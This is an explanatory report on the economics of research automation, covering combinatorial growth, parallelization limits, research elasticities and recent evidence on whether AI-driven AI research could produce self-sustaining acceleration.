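When the economist Paul Romer presented calculations of the vast number of possible combinations, George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream. Most combinations surely are useless, but that doesn't rule out an explosion. In the pairs-only case, making useful pairs ten times rarer would delay the explosion from year 200 to year 2,000. To prevent it, the useful share has to keep falling as goods accumulate. If the share halves whenever the number of goods doubles, growth is only exponential, and if the share falls faster, growth is slower than exponential.

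New combinations may also make poor building blocks. Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, examined 65 million combinations of up to five ingredients that occur in real cooking recipes. Only 9,839 of them would help cooks make more dishes if kept ready-made as a single ingredient. The recursion, by contrast, assumes that each new good is as likely as any other to lead to something else.

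Even if enough useful combinations exist, somebody has to test them. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), Weitzman argued that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones, more than their ability to think of them. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates this with 100 ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1 per cent of pairs work, testing them all brings the total to 149 ideas, which can be paired in turn. After five rounds there are 1.6 million untested pairs, and after six there are 153 million. At $1 million a test, checking the 1.6 million would cost less than a tenth of US GDP in 2020, but checking the 153 million would cost more than seven times that GDP. From then on the budget limits progress, and if a constant share of tests succeeds, the economy settles into exponential growth.

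Jones's model requires the number of recipes to grow much faster than exponentially. If every test used up resources, no research budget could keep up, and growth would slow down. Jones replies that researchers can immediately dismiss bad recipes, such as chicken ice cream, and spend their time on the few promising ones, much as chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining every line of play.

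AI might help with exactly this kind of sorting. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, discuss systems that predict which chemical compounds are worth testing as drugs. In their model, a researcher who can draw on x pieces of knowledge makes discoveries at a rate proportional to

(2^(θx) − 1)/θ

where θ, between 0 and 1, is higher when useful combinations are easier to find. As θ approaches zero, the rate becomes proportional to x, so doubling a researcher's knowledge doubles discoveries. With θ = 0.1, going from 100 pieces of knowledge to 200 multiplies discoveries by about a thousand. A tool that raised θ only slightly and kept it there could therefore have a huge effect.

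In later work, Agrawal and colleagues doubted that AI could keep this up. As *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains, 266 ideas make about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, so any AI would eventually fall behind, although it might speed up discovery for a while. Jones notes that their later model assumes the benefit of extra combinations fades to nothing, specifically to avoid explosive growth. The number of combinations doesn't show whether that assumption is correct, because human inventors have never searched more than a tiny fraction of them either. That depends on whether AI can keep predicting which few are worth testing as the number of ideas grows.

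## How fast can research go when some steps must wait for others?

Researchers cannot test all their ideas at once if some tests depend on the results of others, even if they know exactly which ideas are worth testing. Suppose a project has 100 tasks and each takes one person a week. If each task depends on the one before it, the project takes 100 weeks however many people work on it. If the tasks form ten groups of ten, and nobody can start a group before the previous one is complete, the project takes ten weeks with either ten people or a thousand.

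| Workers | Weeks for one chain of 100 | Weeks for ten layers of ten | Weeks for 100 independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 30 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |

Computer scientists have a general rule for this, which they use for splitting a program among processors. Let W be the total number of one-week tasks, D the depth and p the number of workers. The time T in weeks then satisfies

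max(W/p, D) ≤ T ≤ W/p + D

The lower bound holds because p workers can do at most p tasks a week, and extra workers don't shorten the longest chain. The upper bound holds as long as nobody sits idle while a task is ready. Everybody is busy in at most W/p weeks. In every other week somebody has nothing to do, so every available task already has a person on it. The longest remaining chain then gets one task shorter, which can happen at most D times.

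The upper bound is never more than twice the lower one, so the total work W and depth D of a technology graph are enough to estimate the time to within a factor of two. The main limit changes from total work to depth at roughly W/D workers, which is ten for the layered project. Adding workers speeds up research almost in proportion when there are far fewer than that, and hardly at all when there are far more.

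This assumes that a task takes a fixed amount of labour. In some research, people try things until one works, so the time needed depends partly on luck. Suppose each of the ten tasks in a layer takes a random time that averages a week, with success equally likely at any moment. The slowest task then takes 2.9 weeks on average, so ten people working on one task each need about 29 weeks for all ten layers. With a hundred people, ten on each task, the average total would fall to about 2.9 weeks if their attempts were independent. Extra researchers can therefore shorten a chain of steps that depend on luck, provided that they don't all try the same things.

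### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a simpler version of the argument in 1967. If a fraction f of the work can go S times as fast and the rest can't speed up at all, then

speed-up = 1/(1 − f + f/S)

If 90 per cent of a job can be divided among workers, a hundred workers finish it about nine times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast.

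*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies Amdahl's law to science. If AI makes 40 per cent of scientific work 90 times as fast, science as a whole speeds up by only about 65 per cent, and infinitely fast AI would raise that to 67 per cent. Duraisamy admits the analysis is simplistic, partly because the bottlenecks themselves may change.

One of the things that can change is what people spend their time on. Once AI does most of the tasks in a research project, the staff can all move to the tasks that remain. People may also be able to make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another, for example by running extra simulations when real experiments are scarce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the most that L people can achieve with unlimited computing power:

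maximum research capacity = L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In this example, α is 0.9. As σ approaches 0, the maximum approaches ten times what people could do alone, which is the limit given by Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, the maximum is 100 times, and if σ is 0.8, it is 100,000 times. There is a fixed maximum in every case, but without knowing σ, we can infer little from that about how fast research could go.

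Benjamin Jones (not the Jones who wrote *Recipes and Economic Growth*) builds a similar model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. In his model, AI's effect on any field, from cancer drugs to software, depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people who work with AI assistants, and treats the novel part of their work as the part that can't be sped up.

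The same paper mentions a counterpoint that John Gustafson made in 1988. People with more processors often want to solve a bigger problem in the same time, rather than the same problem sooner. Likewise, a thousand researchers would still need at least ten weeks to finish the ten layers of ten tasks, but in that time they could finish ten layers of a thousand. A larger laboratory might therefore reach a given milestone no earlier than a smaller one but know far more by then. How much that extra knowledge is worth depends on whether the extra tasks are as useful as the original ones.

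### Faster thinking and slow experiments

Researchers who think faster can shorten a chain of tasks in a way that extra researchers can't. If everyone works ten times as fast, a chain of 100 one-week tasks takes ten weeks instead of 100. AI may provide both more researchers and faster ones, so forecasts depend heavily on which of the two the forecaster has in mind.

Experiments limit how much faster thinking can speed up research. Suppose each task in the chain takes three days of thinking and a four-day experiment. Researchers who think 50 times as fast finish each task in just over four days instead of seven, so the chain goes only about 1.7 times as fast. Adding researchers doesn't shorten the experiments either. They could save more time by planning well enough to need fewer experiments, or by replacing some with calculation.

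*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up fields unevenly. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology should gain most, because researchers can make progress there by reasoning or simulation. Particle physics and drug development should gain less, because their experiments are slow or expensive.

AI research lies between these groups. Its experiments run on computers, but many are long sequences of calculations that must be done in order. In the contest related to the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, training takes about 2,900 steps, and each starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. Developers can split a step across many chips, but adding chips helps only up to a point because they spend a growing share of their time exchanging data.

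Researchers also have to wait for larger models before they can see the value of some ideas. Epoch AI describes multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers first tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its value was not obvious. It became important when models grew. Perhaps somebody could have calculated its value in advance, but even a huge number of researchers in 2019 could not have observed it without much larger models.

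### Researchers to the power λ

Economists rarely draw a graph of the tasks. They usually assume that progress at a given moment is proportional to the number of researchers, R, raised to a fixed power:

rate of progress ∝ R^λ

The power λ is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Lower values account for duplicated work and the difficulty of managing more people.

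| Researchers | Progress if λ = 0.4 | Progress if λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.3 times as fast | 1.7 times as fast |
| 10 times as many | 2.5 times as fast | 5.6 times as fast |
| 100 times as many | 6.3 times as fast | 32 times as fast |

Unlike the rule for W and D, the formula has no ceiling. It also differs from Brooks's law, named after the software engineer Fred Brooks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* summarises that law as communication overhead growing with the square of a team's size. If each person lost 0.1 per cent of the working day to each colleague, a team's output would peak at about 500 people and fall to almost nothing at 1,000. Real organisations avoid this by dividing into groups, so that most pairs of people never need to talk.

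The evidence for any particular λ is thin, partly because ideas also get harder to find as technology advances, and historical data mix the two effects. Suppose the growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to R^λ/A^β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers, R, grows by 4 per cent a year and technology improves by a steady 2 per cent, then β must be twice λ. But λ = 0.4 with β = 0.8 fits this history exactly as well as λ = 0.75 with β = 1.5, so we can infer only the ratio of the two. That ratio matters for whether AI research could accelerate itself, but it doesn't determine whether a sudden hundredfold increase in researchers would at first speed up progress 6-fold or 32-fold.

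The choice of λ can matter less for when AI can do all jobs. *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* lowers λ in Davidson's 2023 takeoff model from 0.7 to 0.1. A hundred times as many researchers make progress 25 times as fast when λ is 0.7, but only 1.6 times as fast when it is 0.1. The change delays full automation by only five years on the model's best-guess settings and two years on its aggressive ones. This is probably partly because the huge AI workforce arrives only near the end of the period before full automation, so λ should matter more for what happens afterwards.

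### Deep or wide?

In a 2025 thought experiment, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland consider the number and speed of researchers together by comparing three imaginary AI companies. All three have the same total computing power, equal to ten million years' use of one H100 chip, but very different amounts of time and staff.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
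|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company that has hired quickly | Among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, so each has 50 years of working time in a calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland expect NormalCorp to match everything SlowCorp achieves in at most a tenth of a year. They argue that if having less time and fewer staff slows research that much, having more of both should speed it up about as much. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

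The guess includes a severe penalty for adding researchers. It uses a λ of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees but only 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so the fivefold increase and the 50-fold increase each multiply progress by only about three. Most of the expected benefit therefore comes from speed. Fifty times the speed and three times the benefit from numbers would multiply to about 150, so a guess of 20 leaves a lot of room for limited computing power to slow the researchers.

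Greenblatt and Lifland give a reason to expect that thinking faster would help research as much as thinking slower would hurt it. They imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people, to whom NormalCorp would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. The aliens might expect only a small gain from reaching our speed, just as we might expect only a small gain from going beyond it. If the returns to speed ran out just above the human level, we would be right and the aliens wrong, but Greenblatt and Lifland see no particular reason why they would run out there.

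One reader of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* doubted that using ten times as many chips could make a training run ten times as fast. Greenblatt and Lifland had asked readers to ignore this difficulty, for instance by imagining that SlowCorp's chips were 50 times as fast. The comparison therefore sets aside the part of an experiment that has to happen in sequence, which may be one of the main limits on real AI research.

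Another objection was that SlowCorp looks so slow because AI companies have adapted to their present mix of staff and chips. If they had always had few people and vast numbers of chips, they would have automated more experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody knows by how much.

A third reader thought that a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and that a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a 20-fold one. The reply was that even with a λ of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would help about as much as making them five times as fast, and that AutomatedCorp's researchers are also 50 times as fast.

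A commenter then complained that people were mostly trading intuitions about the shape of the technology graph. Some imagined it as deep and narrow and guessed that extra workers would make almost no difference. Others imagined it as wide, with ways around any slow step, and guessed a fivefold speed-up. The commenter suggested building toy models to find out how the graph's ratio of width to depth affects the speed-up. The person who had proposed 0.4 doubted that such models would add much to the existing evidence from how parallel AI research is today and what economists usually find. That person described 0.4 as about the harshest penalty they had heard of and believed it came from studies of software engineering, but didn't name one.

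A toy model is easy to build. Take 10,000 one-week tasks and give them to 100 workers, then to 5,000.

| Shape of the graph | Weeks with 100 workers | Weeks with 5,000 workers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 layers of 100 tasks | 100 | 100 | None |
| 20 layers of 500 tasks | 100 | 20 | 5-fold |
| 2 layers of 5,000 tasks | 100 | 2 | 50-fold |

The model reproduces both guesses, so it doesn't settle which is right, but it does show a weakness in the reply. With 100 workers, all three projects take 100 weeks and keep everybody busy throughout, so someone who looked only at how parallel the research was at that size could not tell the graphs apart. Economists' findings have the same limitation if their data come from workforces far smaller than the one AI might supply.

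### Trammell's parallelization technology

The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that no fixed λ can hold for an unlimited number of researchers. Unlike a second identical factory, which makes as many goods as the first, a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because two copies of a blueprint are worth no more than one. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

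With a fixed λ of 0.75, about two million times as many researchers would do a year's research in ten minutes. With λ = 0.4, it would take over 600 billion times as many, but the formula still implies that enough researchers could do it. Trammell's robot factory example shows why this can't be right, since no number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. But better tools could raise the limit on how fast research can go. For example, an accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once.

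Trammell therefore adds to the usual model *parallelization technology*, the tools and organisation that let many researchers work usefully at once. Whichever is scarcer, this technology or the supply of researchers, limits progress. One example of this technology is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that a single project can make good use of more computing power.

A limit of this kind could go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a laboratory has one unit of researchers and could use eight. If the researchers double every three months and the number it can use doubles every year, both reach 16 after one year. The limit has no effect until then, but afterwards the number of researchers who contribute doubles only once a year instead of four times. Trammell thinks that a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to organise them,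 so we may not be able to learn much from past growth about where the limit is.

Once AI fully automates research, there are three possible cases.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs | An explosion, as in the usual model |
| Faster than technology in general, but more slowly than research inputs | A slower explosion |
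| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

The equation dA/dt = k·Aʳ gives a rough idea of how much these cases differ. If A initially grows at 10 per cent a year, it becomes infinite in year 10 when r = 2, in year 50 when r = 1.2, and never when r = 1.

Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. But historical estimates are less conclusive than people have assumed. If AI algorithms have improved more slowly than the research inputs behind them, neither model predicts an explosion with fixed inputs. If the algorithms have improved faster, the usual model predicts an explosion, while in Trammell's model the outcome also depends on parallelization technology. The argument is about ideas rather than goods, so it gives no reason to expect the same limit on robots that build more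 robots.

### Why more chips and more agents may not be enough

No developer could have enough chips to run every possible experiment at once. Trammell points out that a model with ten trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings. Storing them all with today's technology would need a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

If an experiment has four possible outcomes, a laboratory can start the next experiment before the first has finished by running one version for each outcome. It then runs five experiments instead of two and finishes in half the time. But compressing a chain of ten such experiments into the time of one takes about 350,000 experiments, of which all but ten are wasted. Each further step in the chain multiplies the number of experiments by about four.

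Computer engineers use the same trick, called speculative execution, in which processors start on tasks they may later have to discard. I-Connect007 reports that decades of research on one common problem, calculating the maximum flow through a network, had produced a program that ran only eight times as fast on 256 processors. Fractal, a system built by Daniel Sanchez of MIT and colleagues, achieved a 322-fold speed-up. Dividing a fixed amount of work among 256 processors can't by itself make it more than 256 times as fast, so some of the gain must have come from something else. Still, the example shows that a problem can look hard to divide for decades mainly because nobody has found a good way to divide it.

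Trammell identifies two limits on AI research in particular. The first is the serial depth of experiments, or how many steps must run one after another. More chips let researchers run more experiments side by side, but only advances such as faster chips shorten each one. The second is coordination, because a million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

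New copies of an AI researcher can start with everything the old ones know, and they can share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects these advantages to produce a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. If AI systems later learn to share what they know directly, instead of through written messages, coordination may become even easier, and the length of experiments would then limit research more than coordination would.

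Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI researchers are currently much less varied than human ones, though developers may eventually be able to make them more varied than humans. Variety matters especially for the lottery-like steps, where ten attempts are worth ten times as much as one only if they are independent.

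AI could speed up research by adding researchers, but each AI researcher could also get better at choosing what to try. Avoiding a useless experiment shortens the chain of sequential steps, even if no more work is done in parallel.

### How to measure the limit

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed period. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Researchers could then measure how much better coordination tools raise that limit. Because every group would start from the same point, it would be easier to separate the effect of group size from the growing difficulty of later improvements, although larger groups would still reach harder problems sooner.

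Existing results don't answer the question. AI agents have made some progress in the contest related to the speedrun, but nobody has reported how far a tenth as many agents would have got.

Even a careful version of the test would probably make research look easier to do in parallel than it is at the leading companies. A record-setting speedrun takes under a minute and a half, so agents can try an idea, see the result and try again hundreds of times a day. The test would therefore measure coordination quite well, but it would barely measure how much long experiments slow research when each must wait for the last. Researchers could partly correct for this by making the agents wait a day for each result.

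In the full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, Trammell also suggests studying the history of the speedrun. People could have found its improvements at the same time if the improvements work independently of each other, but probably had to find them in sequence if they work much better together than apart.

In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on small models, the improvements had a smaller combined benefit than one would predict from measuring each separately. This would happen if removing any one improvement also reduced the benefit of the others. By Trammell's reasoning, this is evidence for depth, but it is weak because two components can work best together even if different people could have invented them at the same time.

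## What changes when AI does the research?

So far this report has taken the number of researchers as given. Once AI does the research, better AI also means more researchers. An improvement that halves the computing power each AI researcher needs lets a company run twice as many on the same chips, and the extra researchers can then look for the next improvement. Progress will speed up only if this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

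Most forecasters start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones, who also wrote *Recipes and Economic Growth*, introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is research labour, A is algorithmic efficiency and δ is a constant. As before, λ accounts for duplicated work and β for advances getting harder to find. If β = 1, each time A doubles, its growth rate halves unless L rises.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

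dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

This has the same form as dA/dt = k·Aʳ, with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth accelerates only when λ exceeds β. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| λ | β | Exponent of A | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.4 | −0.65 | 3.1 times as long |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | The same |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.84 times as long |

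The first row uses values for the whole economy, which clearly fail the test and fit the historical record. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts growth in research effort at about 4 per cent a year and growth in productivity at 1.25 per cent. As before, we can infer only the ratio λ/β from steady growth, and it is 0.31, the same as 0.75/2.4. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this ratio the returns to research, and growth accelerates if it is above 1.

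### Why AI software might pass the test

Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the test with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, and the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months if the pattern continues. Advances get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

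Estimates of the returns to research in computing, most of them by Epoch AI, are much higher than the figure for the whole economy.

| Field | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.31 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning under constraints | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
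| Cost of computing on AI chips, 2006–2022 | About 5 |

Part of the gap arises because A measures productivity, which reflects the value of what the economy produces, while the figures for software mostly reflect how much computing a fixed task needs. A chess program that needs a thousandth of the computing isn't worth a thousand times as much to its owner. But for AI that does research, computing is the right unit, because the amount each AI researcher needs determines how many can run on the available chips.

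The software estimates are also rough. The one for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4 and uses the number of people in the field to measure research effort. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate to between 1 and 4 because efficiency figures omit new abilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because software improved while computing power was growing quickly. More chips let researchers run more experiments and find the easy improvements at each new scale. With a fixed stock, they would run out of easy improvements sooner. This worry is more serious given Gundlach and colleagues' later finding that most of the efficiency gain in language models depended on scale.

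*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the returns for efficiency at 1.07, almost exactly at the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The paper also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, and its estimate for capability, 3.45, is further above the threshold. Both kinds of progress are needed because efficiency gains alone are eventually limited by tasks that only people can do, while capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks. Acceleration sustained itself in 49 per cent of the paper's simulations. The share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. Forecasts therefore depend mostly on the returns for efficiency, which nobody has measured well.

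Even if returns exceed 1, each round of improvement takes time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University calls the length of a round the *generation time*. If developers always need three months to build the next model, only four generations fit in a year, and A stays finite at every date however large the improvements are. A can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

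Eth and Davidson think developers could shorten training runs a long way. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could finish its next run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain to put toward a better model. If the first run took two months and each later run took half as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into four months. In practice, some steps have a minimum length, for the reasons Trammell gives about serial depth. Progress could still be extremely fast once training reached that minimum, but it would no longer approach infinity.

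### Adding up the loops

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI research has already reached self-sustaining acceleration. They define this as AI progress that keeps speeding up without any increase in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

One way to model AI research is to draw a diagram with an arrow wherever one quantity affects another, and give each arrow an elasticity. Multiplying the elasticities along a feedback loop gives the loop's strength. The sum of the loops' strengths is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates if that sum is above 1.

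The basic model has two loops. In the first, past advances directly make new ones harder or easier to find, with a strength of 1 − β. In the second, greater efficiency raises AI capability, which speeds up research. Suppose β is 1.4, so the direct loop has a strength of −0.4. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability speeds up research by 0.5 per cent, the total is −0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. This is below 1, so progress slows down. If each 1 per cent of capability speeds up research by 0.75 per cent instead, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. A small change in how much AI helps can therefore turn slowing progress into accelerating progress, without any large insight.

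The loops can also weaken as progress continues. Research may run short of human judgement, data, or the chips needed for training, experiments and running the AI researchers themselves. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of the work than others, which would produce temporary "growth spurts". Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training about 1.8 times as efficient overall, and improving it further could never make training more than twice as efficient.

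Scale could be another bottleneck. In an extreme case, capability equals min(A, T)·T, where T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. A more hopeful reading of Gundlach and colleagues' results is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected more chips, and could look for other kinds if the supply stopped growing.

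### Fifteen per cent against nine

To test the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure overall capability with Epoch AI's index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so the returns to research are 1. In Epoch's data, tripling training compute is associated with a gain of about seven points on the index, and they assume that tripling efficiency has the same effect. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort without new staff or chips. That requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent, continuously compounded.

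Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI clearly helped engineers. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. From that fourfold gain over 16 points, they estimate the actual effect at about 9 per cent a point, compounded. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive.

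The 9 per cent figure is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. But the figure is an average over a period in which AI went from giving little help to giving a lot, so the gain may have been larger near the end of the period than at the start.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate it is based on. The paper cites one estimate that algorithmic efficiency across all AI software improves tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, so 9 per cent is enough. If efficiency improves only 2.5-fold a year, the paper's figure for pretraining at the largest scale, the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. The calculation shows which quantities matter, but it's weak evidence that the loop is currently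 below the threshold.

Passing the test might also matter less outside AI laboratories than expected. AI could become excellent at optimising algorithms, where it can check its results quickly, while its broader abilities improved at the usual rate because they depend on scarce data. AI research would then accelerate sharply, but the economy would change much less.

### Several fields that speed each other up

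Eth and Davidson hold hardware fixed to see whether software could accelerate on its own. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) drops that restriction and models a network of fields in which advances in one make research in others more productive.

Two fields can accelerate together even if neither could do so alone. Suppose a 1 per cent advance in software raises the rate of improvement by 0.7 per cent in software and 0.5 per cent in chips, while a 1 per cent advance in chips raises it by 0.7 per cent in chips and 0.5 per cent in software. Either field would slow down on its own, because 0.7 is below 1. But when both advance by 1 per cent, the rate of improvement in each rises by 1.2 per cent, which is enough for both to accelerate.

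The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to the remaining tasks fast enough.

A low estimate for software alone therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. But feedback loops that run through chip factories and company revenues take longer than loops that run through code, so people would probably see this kind of acceleration build up over years. A software explosion on existing chips could give them only months of warning.

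### What the laboratories' records show

METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up. This is a faster trend rather than a jump, because after a year at double speed, progress is only one year ahead of where the old trend would have put it.

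It is also the most direct evidence so far that the feedback loop has a noticeable effect, but it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. AI could double the speed of research, which could then slow down again as improvements got harder to find. To rule that out, METR would have to see progress keep speeding up without further growth in Anthropic's staff and chips. Outsiders also can't check much of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

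The sharpest break in trend is in OpenAI's *pretraining loss*, the error its base models make when predicting unseen text, measured here on OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that this loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in computing removes a similar fraction of a shrinking error.

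If the loss fell at seven times its old speed for nine or ten months, it would end up four and a half to five years ahead of its earlier trend. That is a large departure, but it is well below the ten years that AI Impacts used as its lowest cut-off, and it would have built up over months. The loss also reflects computing power, data and algorithms together, so we can't tell from a fall in the loss how much AI researchers contributed.

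In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Two dates can't show whether automation is accelerating, and researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over as the agents improved. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users, so a project that needs both would still have to wait for people to write much of that code.

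Choosing the right experiment may matter more than carrying it out, especially when chips are scarce. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 AI models eight open-ended AI research tasks with up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, and the same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for all of them. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts, who had the same agent and computing budget.

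Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, so it needed less than half as much computing time to reach a given score. The estimate has a wide uncertainty range, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

The quality of the models' final results has grown more steadily, doubling about every 15 months over the whole period with no clear break. Both trends can be right if scores rise slowly late in a run, since a slightly better score then saves many hours. A laboratory short of chips would care about the hours saved, while one seeking a result nobody has reached before would care more about the final score.

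Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. They found none in the humans' submissions either, so the result reflects the short, well-defined tasks more than a difference between people and AI. Real research is also messier than these tasks, and when they hid the scoring rule on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved.

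AI can also speed up research by improving experiments, an effect that Cunningham and colleagues left out. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that each extra point on Epoch's index now makes experiments about 15 per cent more productive. At that rate, the feedback loop in a fully automated laboratory would sustain itself if each point were also equivalent to having at least about 21 per cent more AI researchers. Existing estimates of that figure run from 15 to 30 per cent. If a third of research spending still went to people, only estimates in the upper half of that range would be high enough, and none would be once experiments took up more than about 30 per cent of spending. TasteVal shows a faster trend in one input to research, which could make the loop sustain itself if AI also took over nearly everything else.

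### Naam's doubts

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but expects sharply diminishing returns. He argues that companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up the present pace, and that better AI may only offset the growing difficulty of research. He also argues that benchmark results exaggerate how much AI can do in real laboratories.

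Naam uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own figures of 15 and 9 per cent imply a gap of less than twofold. Much of the difference could come from different assumptions about how much AI helps. If AI made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the same 16 points, the model would give Naam's range. That guess isn't unreasonable, because a METR survey of technical workers, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and people in such surveys may overestimate their gains.

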